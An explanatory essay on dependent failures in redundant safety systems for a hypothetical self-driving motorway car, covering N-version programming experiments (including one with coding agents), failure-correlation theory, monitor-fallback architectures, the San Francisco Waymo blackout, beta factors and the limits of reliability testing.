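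About half of the 45 faults caused failures that coincided with those of other programs. For instance, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. These comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but rounding can make their results differ. Other students considered only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods rather than the requirements, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

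Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs per million, while a group of three, in which at least two had to be right, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about one failure per million inputs.

#### The criticism

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length, including that the programming process was casual, the 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In the critics' own study, by contrast, six teams wrote a program in six languages, and only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

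Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their critics had published no test of whether failures coincided. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the rival study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left its teams less room to write different programs than the six-page specification in their own study did.

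The critics may well be right that a stricter process would have removed many of the faults, but this doesn't show that the remaining faults would be independent. The best evidence against them is a later NASA project, which *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes. According to Knight and Leveson, the project used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics took part. They say its results also led to the rejection of independence.

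Knight and Leveson wrote that their result held for their particular problem and that N-version programming might still be useful, but that nobody should calculate its reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently. People often attribute a stronger claim to them.

#### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five programming tools with 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

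Changing the language or the tool didn't eliminate shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle around three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

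Voting in groups of three lowered the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of all possible groups never failed. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the failures that occurred in only one program but not those that programs shared.

The experiment shows that AI models from different companies can make the same mistake when working separately. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and the shared specification as possible reasons. These models wrote ordinary code, so the experiment doesn't measure how often two perception networks miss the same lorry.

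### Why separately built versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain such results without assuming that the programmers copied from each other. Some situations are simply harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails in a given situation. If two versions come from separate teams, the chance that both fail in that situation is θ². Averaged over all situations, this gives

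P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what engineers get by multiplying the average failure probabilities. The variance can't be negative, so the true probability that both paths fail is at least as high as this product. The two are equal only if every situation is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.1 in 1% of situations, such as low sun on a wet road, and 0.0001 in the rest.

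- The mean of θ is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011.
- Independence would give a joint failure probability of 0.0011², or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.
- The true probability is 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 83 times as high.

A failure is evidence that the situation is a hard one. If the primary has just failed, there is a 91% chance that the car is in one of the hard situations. The chance that the second version fails too is then about 9%, although its average is only 0.11%. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) makes the same point with two emergency pumps. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

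Adding versions doesn't solve the problem. With three versions and a majority vote, the failure probability in this example is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, only four times lower than for a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would be about 300 times lower. In a situation where more than half of all versions fail, voting raises the failure probability. If θ is 0.7, a majority vote of three fails with probability 0.78.

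### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee treat the versions as random draws from one population of possible programs, so every version tends to find the same situations hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) drop this assumption. If designers require the two teams to use different methods, each method has its own pattern of hard situations, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

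Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If B does well where A does badly, the pair can fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose method A uses a camera and has a θ of 0.1 in the 1% of driving with low sun. Method B uses radar and has a θ of 0.1 in a different 1%, such as driving past metal structures that produce confusing echoes. Each method has a θ of 0.0001 in the rest of its driving. The joint failure probability is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about a sixth of what it would be if the failures were independent.

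This advantage is fragile, and designers would have to know fairly precisely how much the two weaknesses overlap to rely on it. If a tenth of the low-sun driving also takes place among such structures, the joint probability rises to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, over eight times the independent figure. For certain systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller found the best way to distribute different methods among the versions, but they found no simple rule for systems in which three versions vote.

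Deliberately designing the two paths to differ is still a better plan than hoping that separate teams will think differently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that diversity can be expected to improve reliability, but that people disagree about how much, and that assessing a particular pair of versions is hard. A manufacturer can therefore use the theory to choose a radar-based monitor, but not to quantify the benefit.

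### Measuring shared errors between models and sensors

Engineers can measure the dependence between two perception networks by running both on the same recorded scenes. Suppose the recordings contain 100,000 obstacles, of which the primary network misses 200 and the monitor misses 100. If the misses were independent, both networks would be expected to miss the same obstacle 0.2 times. If the engineers find 20 joint misses, the monitor misses 10% of the obstacles that the primary misses, compared with 0.1% of all obstacles. The 10% rate matters more for the car because the monitor is needed only when the primary is wrong.

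If engineers collect the primary's errors by recording the paths that the monitor rejects in cars on the road, they will miss the cases where the primary and the monitor were both wrong, because the monitor raised no alarm. They need another way to establish what was on the road, such as people who label the recordings or an extra set of sensors on a test car.

Using different types of sensor helps because they have different physical weaknesses. Low sun can dazzle a camera. A lidar provides its own light, but fog and spray scatter it. Radar penetrates fog well but gives only a coarse outline, and its software often discards stationary echoes because signs and bridges produce so many of them. Heavy spray can still affect the camera and the lidar at the same time. The camera and the radar might both miss a stationary overturned lorry if the camera's network was not trained on examples of one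 and the radar's software discards stationary echoes. If one network merges the data from all three sensors, an error in that network affects everything downstream, however different the sensors are.

A small test can't establish that sensors fail independently. In the earlier example of three sensors and 1,000 pedestrians, the expected number of cases in which two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 0.01 if the sensors fail independently. If such cases were 83 times as common, as in the example with low sun, the expected number would still be only about 0.9, and there would be a 40% chance of seeing none, which is also the almost certain result if the sensors are independent.

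Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability levels that life-critical systems require. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure once in 10⁸ hours. Confirming that would take as much driving as the impractical test fleet in the first section. Strong dependence shows up much sooner, so measurements are useful for rejecting a pair of models, even though they can't certify that a pair is independent.

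### Letting the safety path use the learned path's output

Complete separation also makes needless interventions common, because the backup uses none of the primary's information. *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper from Sha's group, describes a design meant to reduce them. Its safety layer finds obstacles with a lidar and a geometric method instead of a neural network. The method is proven to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Below a certain speed, the car can therefore always stop in time for such an obstacle.

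An earlier version of the design brakes for every nearby obstacle that the learned path has missed, even one in an adjacent lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer read the lane boundaries from the learned path. The safety layer then brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

In simulation, with the obstacle in an adjacent lane, the earlier design completed the route in one of ten runs, and the new design completed it in seven. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned controller alone crashed in all ten runs, while both safety designs stopped the car every time.

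The safety argument uses a diagram in which arrows show which function depends on which. The safety layer may use a learned function only if no chain of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector in either direction. According to the paper, lane detection qualifies. If only the obstacle detector is wrong, the lanes are still correct and the car stops. The paper also proves that the guarantee can fail if the safety layer uses a function on which the obstacle detector depends, because one fault could then corrupt both.

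This rule excludes cascading failures between the two functions but not common-cause failures. Lane detection and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar data, and in the simulation one learned model does both. Low sun could make the model miss the lorry and also misplace the lane boundary. The safety layer would then detect the lorry but assign it to the next lane and only release the accelerator.

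The paper gives formulas for the case in which both functions are wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The earlier design fails with probability f₁, and Synergistic Simplex with probability f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃. With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the failure probability is 10% for the earlier design, about 50% for Synergistic Simplex, and 91% without any safety layer.

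The paper argues that a car with wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway, just as it would be with broken brakes, so neither design guarantees safety. This is convincing for a large, lasting error, but a boundary that is wrong for half a second on a straight road may do no harm unless the safety layer uses it to decide that a lorry can be ignored. The experiments assumed correct lanes, working sensors and stationary obstacles, so they didn't test this case.

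The gain is attractive for the motorway car because every needless stop is dangerous. But the designers should first measure how often the lane boundaries are wrong when the primary misses an obstacle. If this is common, the monitor needs a second source for the lane boundaries, such as the crash barriers detected by its own lidar.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights on, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes. This single event put many cars into difficulty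 and overwhelmed the people who were supposed to help them. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports Waymo's explanation that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before they proceed. During the blackout, the cars sent requests faster than the staff could answer them. Hoodline (2025) quotes the company as saying that the resulting "backlog" delayed some responses and added to the congestion. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Waymo had worked closely with city officials throughout, and the company said that most trips had finished before the cars returned to depots or pulled over.

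Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo's account largely supports him, since the cars requested help as designed but the company couldn't provide enough. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo that day to have the cars removed, and The San Francisco Standard (2025) notes that the company may have acted on his request and not on its own initiative. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports that other officials worried stalled taxis could obstruct an evacuation after an earthquake.

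More figures emerged at a public hearing on 2 March 2026.

- Nearly 1,600 times, a car stopped for at least two minutes. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials took this figure from Waymo's data. The Voice of San Francisco gives the same number, which probably has the same origin and so doesn't confirm it independently.
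- At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the original substation fire, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.
- The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent long periods on hold. This figure comes from Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's Department of Emergency Management, whom KTVU quotes.

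Waymo apologised at the hearing. Its representative, Sam Cooper, conceded that the company had not performed well and said it had since worked on its lines of communication. SFCTA adds that Waymo and the city agreed the company relied too heavily on first responders to move disabled cars.

In dependent-failure analysis, the blackout was a common cause. It left many cars at difficult junctions, and their simultaneous requests for help disabled the service meant to resolve such difficulties. The failure then cascaded when stalled cars held up the emergency services. According to Hoodline, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, called the events "a compounding loop of unfortunate incidents".

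Remote help can run out quickly when many cars need it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. That makes 500 requests an hour, and 20 workers can answer 1,200, so the service appears to have plenty of spare capacity. But if a blackout makes all 1,000 cars request help within a few minutes, the last one waits about 50 minutes. This delay could not be predicted from statistics collected on ordinary days, when requests are nearly independent.

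The motorway car doesn't need remote staff to stop, but stopping is also less safe when many cars do it at once. If low sun at one bend makes the monitors in 20 cars of the same model reject their primaries' paths, each fallback will stop its car correctly, but together the stopped cars may block the lanes and the hard shoulder that an ambulance would use. The designers should therefore include other cars of the same model in the dependent-failure analysis, and limit how many of them one event can stop in the same place.

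## Calculating the chance that both paths fail

The motorway car hits the lorry if the primary proposes a dangerous path and the rest of the system doesn't replace it with a safe one. Designers can estimate how often this would happen from three numbers. The numbers here are invented.

- The primary proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours.
- The monitor misses 1 dangerous path in 1,000.
- The fallback fails 1 time in 10,000 when it has to take over.

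An accident requires a dangerous path and then either a miss by the monitor or, if the monitor reacts, a failure of the fallback:

accident rate = 10⁻³ × (10⁻³ + 0.999 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This rate is 110 times Steiner's target of 10⁻⁸. The monitor's misses account for 91% of it, so a perfect fallback would lower the rate only to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, while a perfect monitor would lower it to 10⁻⁷. To meet the target with this primary, the monitor and the fallback together could let through at most 1 dangerous path in 100,000.

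The primary's number is a rate per hour, while the other two are probabilities per dangerous path. Multiplying two hourly rates would give a result "per hour squared", which can't be interpreted without knowing how long each fault lasts.

The formula also leaves out the danger of stopping. This primary triggers about one emergency stop every 1,000 hours. If 1 in 100,000 stops led to a fatal rear-end collision, those collisions alone would account for all the risk the target allows.

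The monitor's miss rate has to be measured on the paths that the primary gets wrong, because situations that are hard for one are often hard for the other. Suppose the monitor also fails in 1% of the situations where the primary fails, and misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The accident rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly ten times the earlier result. The shared 1% accounts for about nine-tenths of that rate, so a monitor that caught every other failure would still leave a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

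### Faults that wait in the fallback

The fallback's failure probability of 1 in 10,000 covers only failures that occur while it is stopping the car. It may also have broken days earlier without anyone noticing. Let λ be the rate of these undetected faults and T the time between tests. A fault occurs between two tests with a probability of about λT and lasts half the interval on average, so the fallback is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. At 10⁻⁵ undetected faults per hour, this fraction depends heavily on the time between tests.

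| Time between tests | Chance that the fallback is already broken | Accident rate per hour, with no shared situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻³ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Latent faults add little to the chance of an accident when the fallback is tested hourly, but when it is tested every 1,000 hours, it causes more accidents than the monitor, even though its hardware and software are unchanged.

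These figures assume that a test finds every fault. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides on process-industry safety systems, adds imperfect testing and common causes of failure to the same kind of calculation. If the car's hourly self-test finds 90% of the faults and a workshop finds the rest every 1,000 hours, the chance that the fallback is already broken is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than with a perfect hourly test. Once the self-test runs every hour, making it more thorough lowers this chance far more than running it more often.

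### The beta factor

For redundant hardware, engineers usually describe shared failures with the beta factor, β. If each unit fails at a rate λ, all of them fail together at a rate βλ. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, this has become the de facto model because IEC 61508 includes it.

If two identical computers each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail within the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. With a β of 2%, a common cause disables both computers 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is 2,000 times as often and 20 times the target of 10⁻⁸. Meeting the target would require a β of at most 0.1%.

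The result therefore depends almost entirely on β, and there is often little evidence for its value. IEC 61508 provides a checklist of 37 questions about matters such as the separation and diversity of the units. Each answer earns a score based on engineering judgement, and the total determines β. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, lists this checklist among several methods for setting β for a particular plant. The blog post *Typical Common Cause?* mentions engineers who enter 2% out of habit.

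Field data are a better basis where they exist. SINTEF's *PDS data handbook* (2021) bases its updated beta factors on much more operating experience with industrial safety equipment. But a value measured on pressure sensors in a process plant is weak evidence about two driving computers and no evidence about two neural networks.

A single β also ignores how many units must fail before the system does. Three sensors are safer if any one of them can trigger a shutdown than if two must agree, because a common cause that disables two of them prevents a shutdown only when two must agree. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* therefore multiplies β by a factor that depends on the voting rule.

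In the motorway car, the 1% of shared situations plays the part of β, but a hardware checklist can't supply it.

### Four designs for a motorway pilot

The calculation so far covers one design and treats each part as either working or failing. Drago and colleagues compare four designs for a Level 4 motorway pilot and distinguish between parts that fall silent and parts that send wrong output. Each design has complex parts and two identical simple units that select commands or vote on them.

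| Design | Complex parts | After a first fault in a complex part | How the car becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three channels, each of which does the whole driving task | The car drives on with the remaining channels | Two faulty channels agree on a dangerous path, or the only channel still active is a faulty one |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback (Kopetz's arrangement) | Primary, monitor and fallback | The car stops | The monitor approves a dangerous path from the controller in charge |
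| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | Primary and fallback, each with its own checker | The fallback stops the car if the primary's layer has failed. Otherwise the car drives on | A checker approves a dangerous path from the layer in charge |
| AD-EYE | Driving channel, supervisor and fallback | The car usually stops, but a fallback that sends wrong output may go unnoticed | The supervisor sets limits that are too loose for a faulty driving channel, or a faulty fallback takes over, since nothing checks its path |

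If the car has no acceptable path left, or loses both of its simple units, it carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre, which may fail.

The three voting channels run different software, so they can produce different paths even when all three are healthy. The voters accept paths that are similar enough, but sometimes they find no majority. Drago and colleagues call this outcome "disagreement" and assign it a separate rate.

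| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of each complex part | 10⁻⁵ per hour | Fixed |
| Failures of each simple part | 10⁻⁶ per hour | Fixed |
| Share of complex-part failures that strike one part alone | 87.5% | 80% to 95% (the paper also gives 85% as the lower end) |
| Chance that a failed complex part sends wrong output instead of falling silent | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Chance that the stored stopping manoeuvre succeeds | 85% | 75% to 95% |
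| Disagreement between healthy voting channels | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per hour | The same three values |

In the model, a car starts out working and ends up either safely stopped or unsafe. Drago and colleagues calculate the probability of each state for up to 35,000 hours of operation and in the very long run.

#### Which design did best

The layer-wise design was the safest over the 35,000 hours, followed by Kopetz's. Voting with little disagreement started out well but fell behind Kopetz's design over time. AD-EYE came next, then voting with medium disagreement, and voting with high disagreement was the least safe.

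The designs ranked quite differently on how long they stayed in operation. Voting with low or medium disagreement lasted longest, followed in order by the layer-wise design, AD-EYE and Kopetz's design. Voting with high disagreement again came last. Kopetz's design goes out of operation early because the car stops whenever any complex part fails. This prevents the car from driving in a weakened state but leaves passengers by the roadside more often.

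In the very long run, every car in the model stops working, either safely or unsafely. AD-EYE had the highest share of safe endings, followed closely by Kopetz's design. The layer-wise design did about as badly as voting with low disagreement, because both keep driving while faults accumulate. The results for the first years are more relevant for a car that has workshop inspections and is scrapped after perhaps 10,000 hours of driving.

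The same inputs can be used for a rough comparison with Steiner's target. In Kopetz's design, a monitor that falls silent triggers the stored manoeuvre. Counting only separate failures, this happens at 10⁻⁵ × 0.875 × 0.7 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the manoeuvre fails 15% of the time. A single monitor fault therefore leads to an unsafe ending about 9 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, roughly 90 times the target. In the layer-wise design, a silent checker disables only its own layer, which probably helps to explain why that design performs better.

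The designers of the motorway car could remove most of this risk by having the decision unit carry out the fallback's current path, instead of a stored one, when the monitor stops sending signals. Under the single-fault assumption, the fallback is still working at that point. The car would then need the stored manoeuvre only after a second fault.

Voting has a similar weakness. At the lowest disagreement rate, 10⁻⁶ per hour, a manoeuvre that fails 15% of the time produces 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ unsafe outcomes per hour, even when no component has failed.

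#### With more and fewer common causes

Drago and colleagues vary the share of common-cause failures but do not test a share of zero. The mean time until the car stopped working fell in all the designs as the share of separate failures rose, so common causes appear to make the car last longer.

Let p be the share of separate failures. If three complex parts each fail separately at a rate λp, and common causes occur at a rate λ(1 − p), the first event of either kind occurs at a rate of λ(1 + 2p). With λ at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the mean time to that event is about 38,500 hours when p is 80% and 34,500 hours when p is 95%. The time is longer at 80% largely because one common cause replaces several separate failures, so the car goes longer without trouble and then loses two or three parts at once. Safe stops also count as failures in this average, so a longer time doesn't imply a safer car.

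The split between safe and unsafe endings hardly changed. For Kopetz's design, this is probably because so much of the danger comes from a single silent monitor and an unreliable stored manoeuvre. Shared failures would probably matter more with a better manoeuvre, so this study does not show that they are unimportant.

#### The other inputs

Raising the chance of wrong output shortened the time to failure for the voting designs, because faulty channels disrupt the vote. It barely affected the layer-wise design. It lengthened the time to failure for Kopetz's design and AD-EYE, because some silent failures in these designs trigger the stored manoeuvre immediately, while wrong output can lead to a controlled stop that takes a little longer. In AD-EYE, wrong output from the fallback can also go unnoticed, so the car keeps driving with a latent fault and the modelled time to failure is longer.

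More wrong output also led to more unsafe endings in the layer-wise design and, to a lesser degree, in the voting designs. The success rate of the stored manoeuvre did not affect how long the cars lasted, but in AD-EYE and Kopetz's design it strongly affected whether they ended safely.

#### Three assumptions behind the ranking

Drago and colleagues assume that simple parts fail only by producing no output. They base this on the parts' intended design, since engineers can fully verify them. Even rare exceptions could push the accident rate above the target. If two such parts each failed at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 1% of those failures produced a wrong command that sent the car out of its lane, the accident rate from this source alone would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, twice the target.

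The calculation also assumes that no common cause affects the simple parts. The two halves of the decision unit are identical, so a voltage surge or a bug could affect both. With a β of 2%, both would stop sending commands at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the stored manoeuvre would end unsafely in 15% of those cases. The resulting rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is tolerable but uses up almost a third of the target. A shared bug that makes both halves send wrong commands would be much worse, because nothing would then trigger the manoeuvre.

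The third assumption, that nobody repairs anything, affects the comparison most. After one of three voting channels fails, the remaining two fail at a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Over another 10,000 hours of driving, the chance of a second failure is 18%. If a workshop replaces the broken channel within ten hours of driving, the chance falls to 0.02%. Repairs would help designs that keep driving after a fault far more than designs that stop, and voting with low disagreement might well do better than Kopetz's design.

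Drago and colleagues argue that the trends should hold in a more detailed model, but they call their results indicative because they have not compared them with real systems. The study is useful for identifying which mechanism harms which design, but it can't show that any of the four designs meets a target of 10⁻⁸.

### What failure-free testing can support

Instead of modelling, a manufacturer could measure the accident rate of the finished car. As in the test-fleet example, claiming with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁸ hours without an accident. If one accident happens, the test must run for about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours in total. Even a car with half the target rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3 × 10⁸ hours without an accident. For a 95% chance, its true rate would have to be about 60 times lower than the target. A more realistic test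 of a million hours without an accident supports only a claim that the rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examine whether better statistical methods could shorten such tests. They wrote it at NASA with flight control in mind. In their example, the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

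One option is to extrapolate from the debugging record. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure probability. Inputs would trigger the later bugs so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

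The failure probability of a redundant system depends on how often its versions fail together, as well as how often each one fails. Suppose three versions of a program run once per second and vote, and each fails once in a million runs. Testing each version to that level is feasible. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. To narrow this range, testers have to measure how often two versions fail together. The probability of such a joint failure can't exceed the system's own failure probability, so confirming that it is small enough is as hard as testing the whole system.

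For the motorway car to meet its target, the monitor must miss no more than 1 in 100,000 of the primary's dangerous paths, even if the fallback never fails. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need to test the monitor on about 300,000 dangerous paths and have it catch them all. The primary produces one every 1,000 hours, so collecting them on the road takes 3 × 10⁸ hours, as long as testing the whole car. Engineers can collect them faster in simulation, but then they have to show that simulated errors resemble real ones.

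Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to reach the same level. An emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a car is, because it rarely has to act. A car can't benefit, and neither can a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs per second.

### Arguing that a simple part has no faults

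In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to avoid part of this difficulty. They ask how likely the simpler channel is to have no dangerous fault at all, rather than trying to measure how often the two channels fail together.

The idea grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which had two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main system contained about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults. The system was therefore required to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³ per demand, meaning each time the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

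Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty B, namely that it fails every time A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, with a probability of at most

pA × pB.

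If pA and pB are known, engineers can multiply pA, the chance that A fails on a demand, by pB, the chance that B has a fault. Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the demand, so a failure of A on one demand doesn't change the chance that B is perfect. Engineers normally can't multiply two channels' failure probabilities, because a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, which makes B more likely to fail too.

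In practice, assessors have to estimate both, and a doubt about the requirements would affect both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults common to the two channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They consider 10⁻³ plausible for pA, 10⁻² for pB and 10⁻⁵ for C, which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. If assessors could justify 10⁻⁴ for each channel, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵ because of C. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause claims, however good the evidence. So a car maker can't use the method to claim 10⁻⁸ unless it can defend a much smaller C.

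The value of pB is also a degree of belief. Formal proof, failure-free testing and a simple design can all lower it, but Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has much experience assigning such numbers. They also describe a method that doesn't assume the two beliefs are independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves up to 15% doubt, which is a lot for a product that millions of people might use. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later studied a weaker condition, in which the simple channel is only "quasi-perfect".

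This argument is compatible with Butler and Finelli's because it relies on proof and simplicity, which they left open as grounds for confidence, and not on testing the pair. Littlewood is no more optimistic about testing than they are, and in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

#### Applying the argument to a monitor

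Littlewood and Rushby extend the method to a simple monitor that watches a complex controller. If the controller fails FA times per hour and the monitor is imperfect with probability PB, dangerous failures that the monitor doesn't catch occur at a rate of at most

M + FA × PB,

where M covers mechanisms that both use, such as a shared sensor. With the invented primary's 10⁻³ per hour and a PB of 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁶. This looks like the first calculation in this section, but it rests on a different claim. The monitor there missed 1 dangerous path in 1,000. Here there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the monitor has any relevant fault at all.

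A monitor can work as designed and still check the wrong thing. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument screens while they were trying to recover. On an Airbus A340 in 2005, two engines stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. A separate device could detect the low level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel control computers had failed.

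A monitored quantity matches the danger it represents better in some situations than in others. Littlewood and Rushby therefore conclude that assessors have to treat the match as a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

This limits the benefit for the motorway car. Engineers might prove that the monitor correctly calculates whether a path hits an obstacle on its list, and claim a small PB for that calculation. They can't make the same claim for the perception software that has to add the overturned lorry to the list. The geometric lidar check in Synergistic Simplex comes closer to supporting such a claim, since its proof covers every obstacle above a certain height, but only while the lidar works as specified. The decision unit is a better candidate because it processes messages and doesn't have to interpret the road.

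### BMW's calculation for a Level 3 car

Werling and colleagues had to estimate a car's risk without assuming that its perception was perfect. They use the term "approval trap" for the attempt to prove safety by driving the finished car. Their solution is to build the car from redundant parts, measure each part and calculate the risk of the whole.

For each dangerous scenario, the engineers estimate how often it occurs, how its details vary, how well each part performs in it and how badly a collision would hurt someone. They separate uncertainty that more data can reduce, such as how often a sensor misses pedestrians, from uncertainty that it can't, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the lane today. They then simulate many random variations of each scenario to estimate the risk, and use a sensitivity analysis to identify the inputs that affect the result most.

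In the earlier three-sensor example, the sensor with no misses had an estimated miss probability of 1/1002 because the calculation adds one miss and two encounters to each sensor's record. This prevents a short run of good luck from reducing the calculated risk to zero.

It doesn't protect against shared misses. If the second-worst sensor also missed just 1% of the pedestrians that the worst sensor missed, the probability that two sensors miss the same pedestrian would rise from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance for this reason, but Butler and Finelli's objection still applies to any dependence too weak to detect in the data.

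BMW also had an easier task than the makers of the motorway car, since its traffic-jam system could ask a driver to take over. The framework has been used in practice, to support the system's regulatory approval. But approval doesn't confirm the calculated risk, and Werling and colleagues warn that they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, which made them somewhat less realistic.

Unlike Drago and colleagues, who give each part a fixed failure rate, they include the road, the weather and the severity of a crash. Their approach is better suited to misread lorries, because how often lorries are misread depends on where the car drives, but it requires far more data.

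We can do a small sensitivity analysis of the motorway car using the invented numbers from the start of this section, including the 1% of situations in which both the primary and the monitor fail.

| Improvement | Accident rate per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Half as many dangerous paths from the primary | 0.55 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Half as many situations that defeat both | 0.61 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Half as many other misses by the monitor | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ |
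| Half as many failures of the fallback | 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ |

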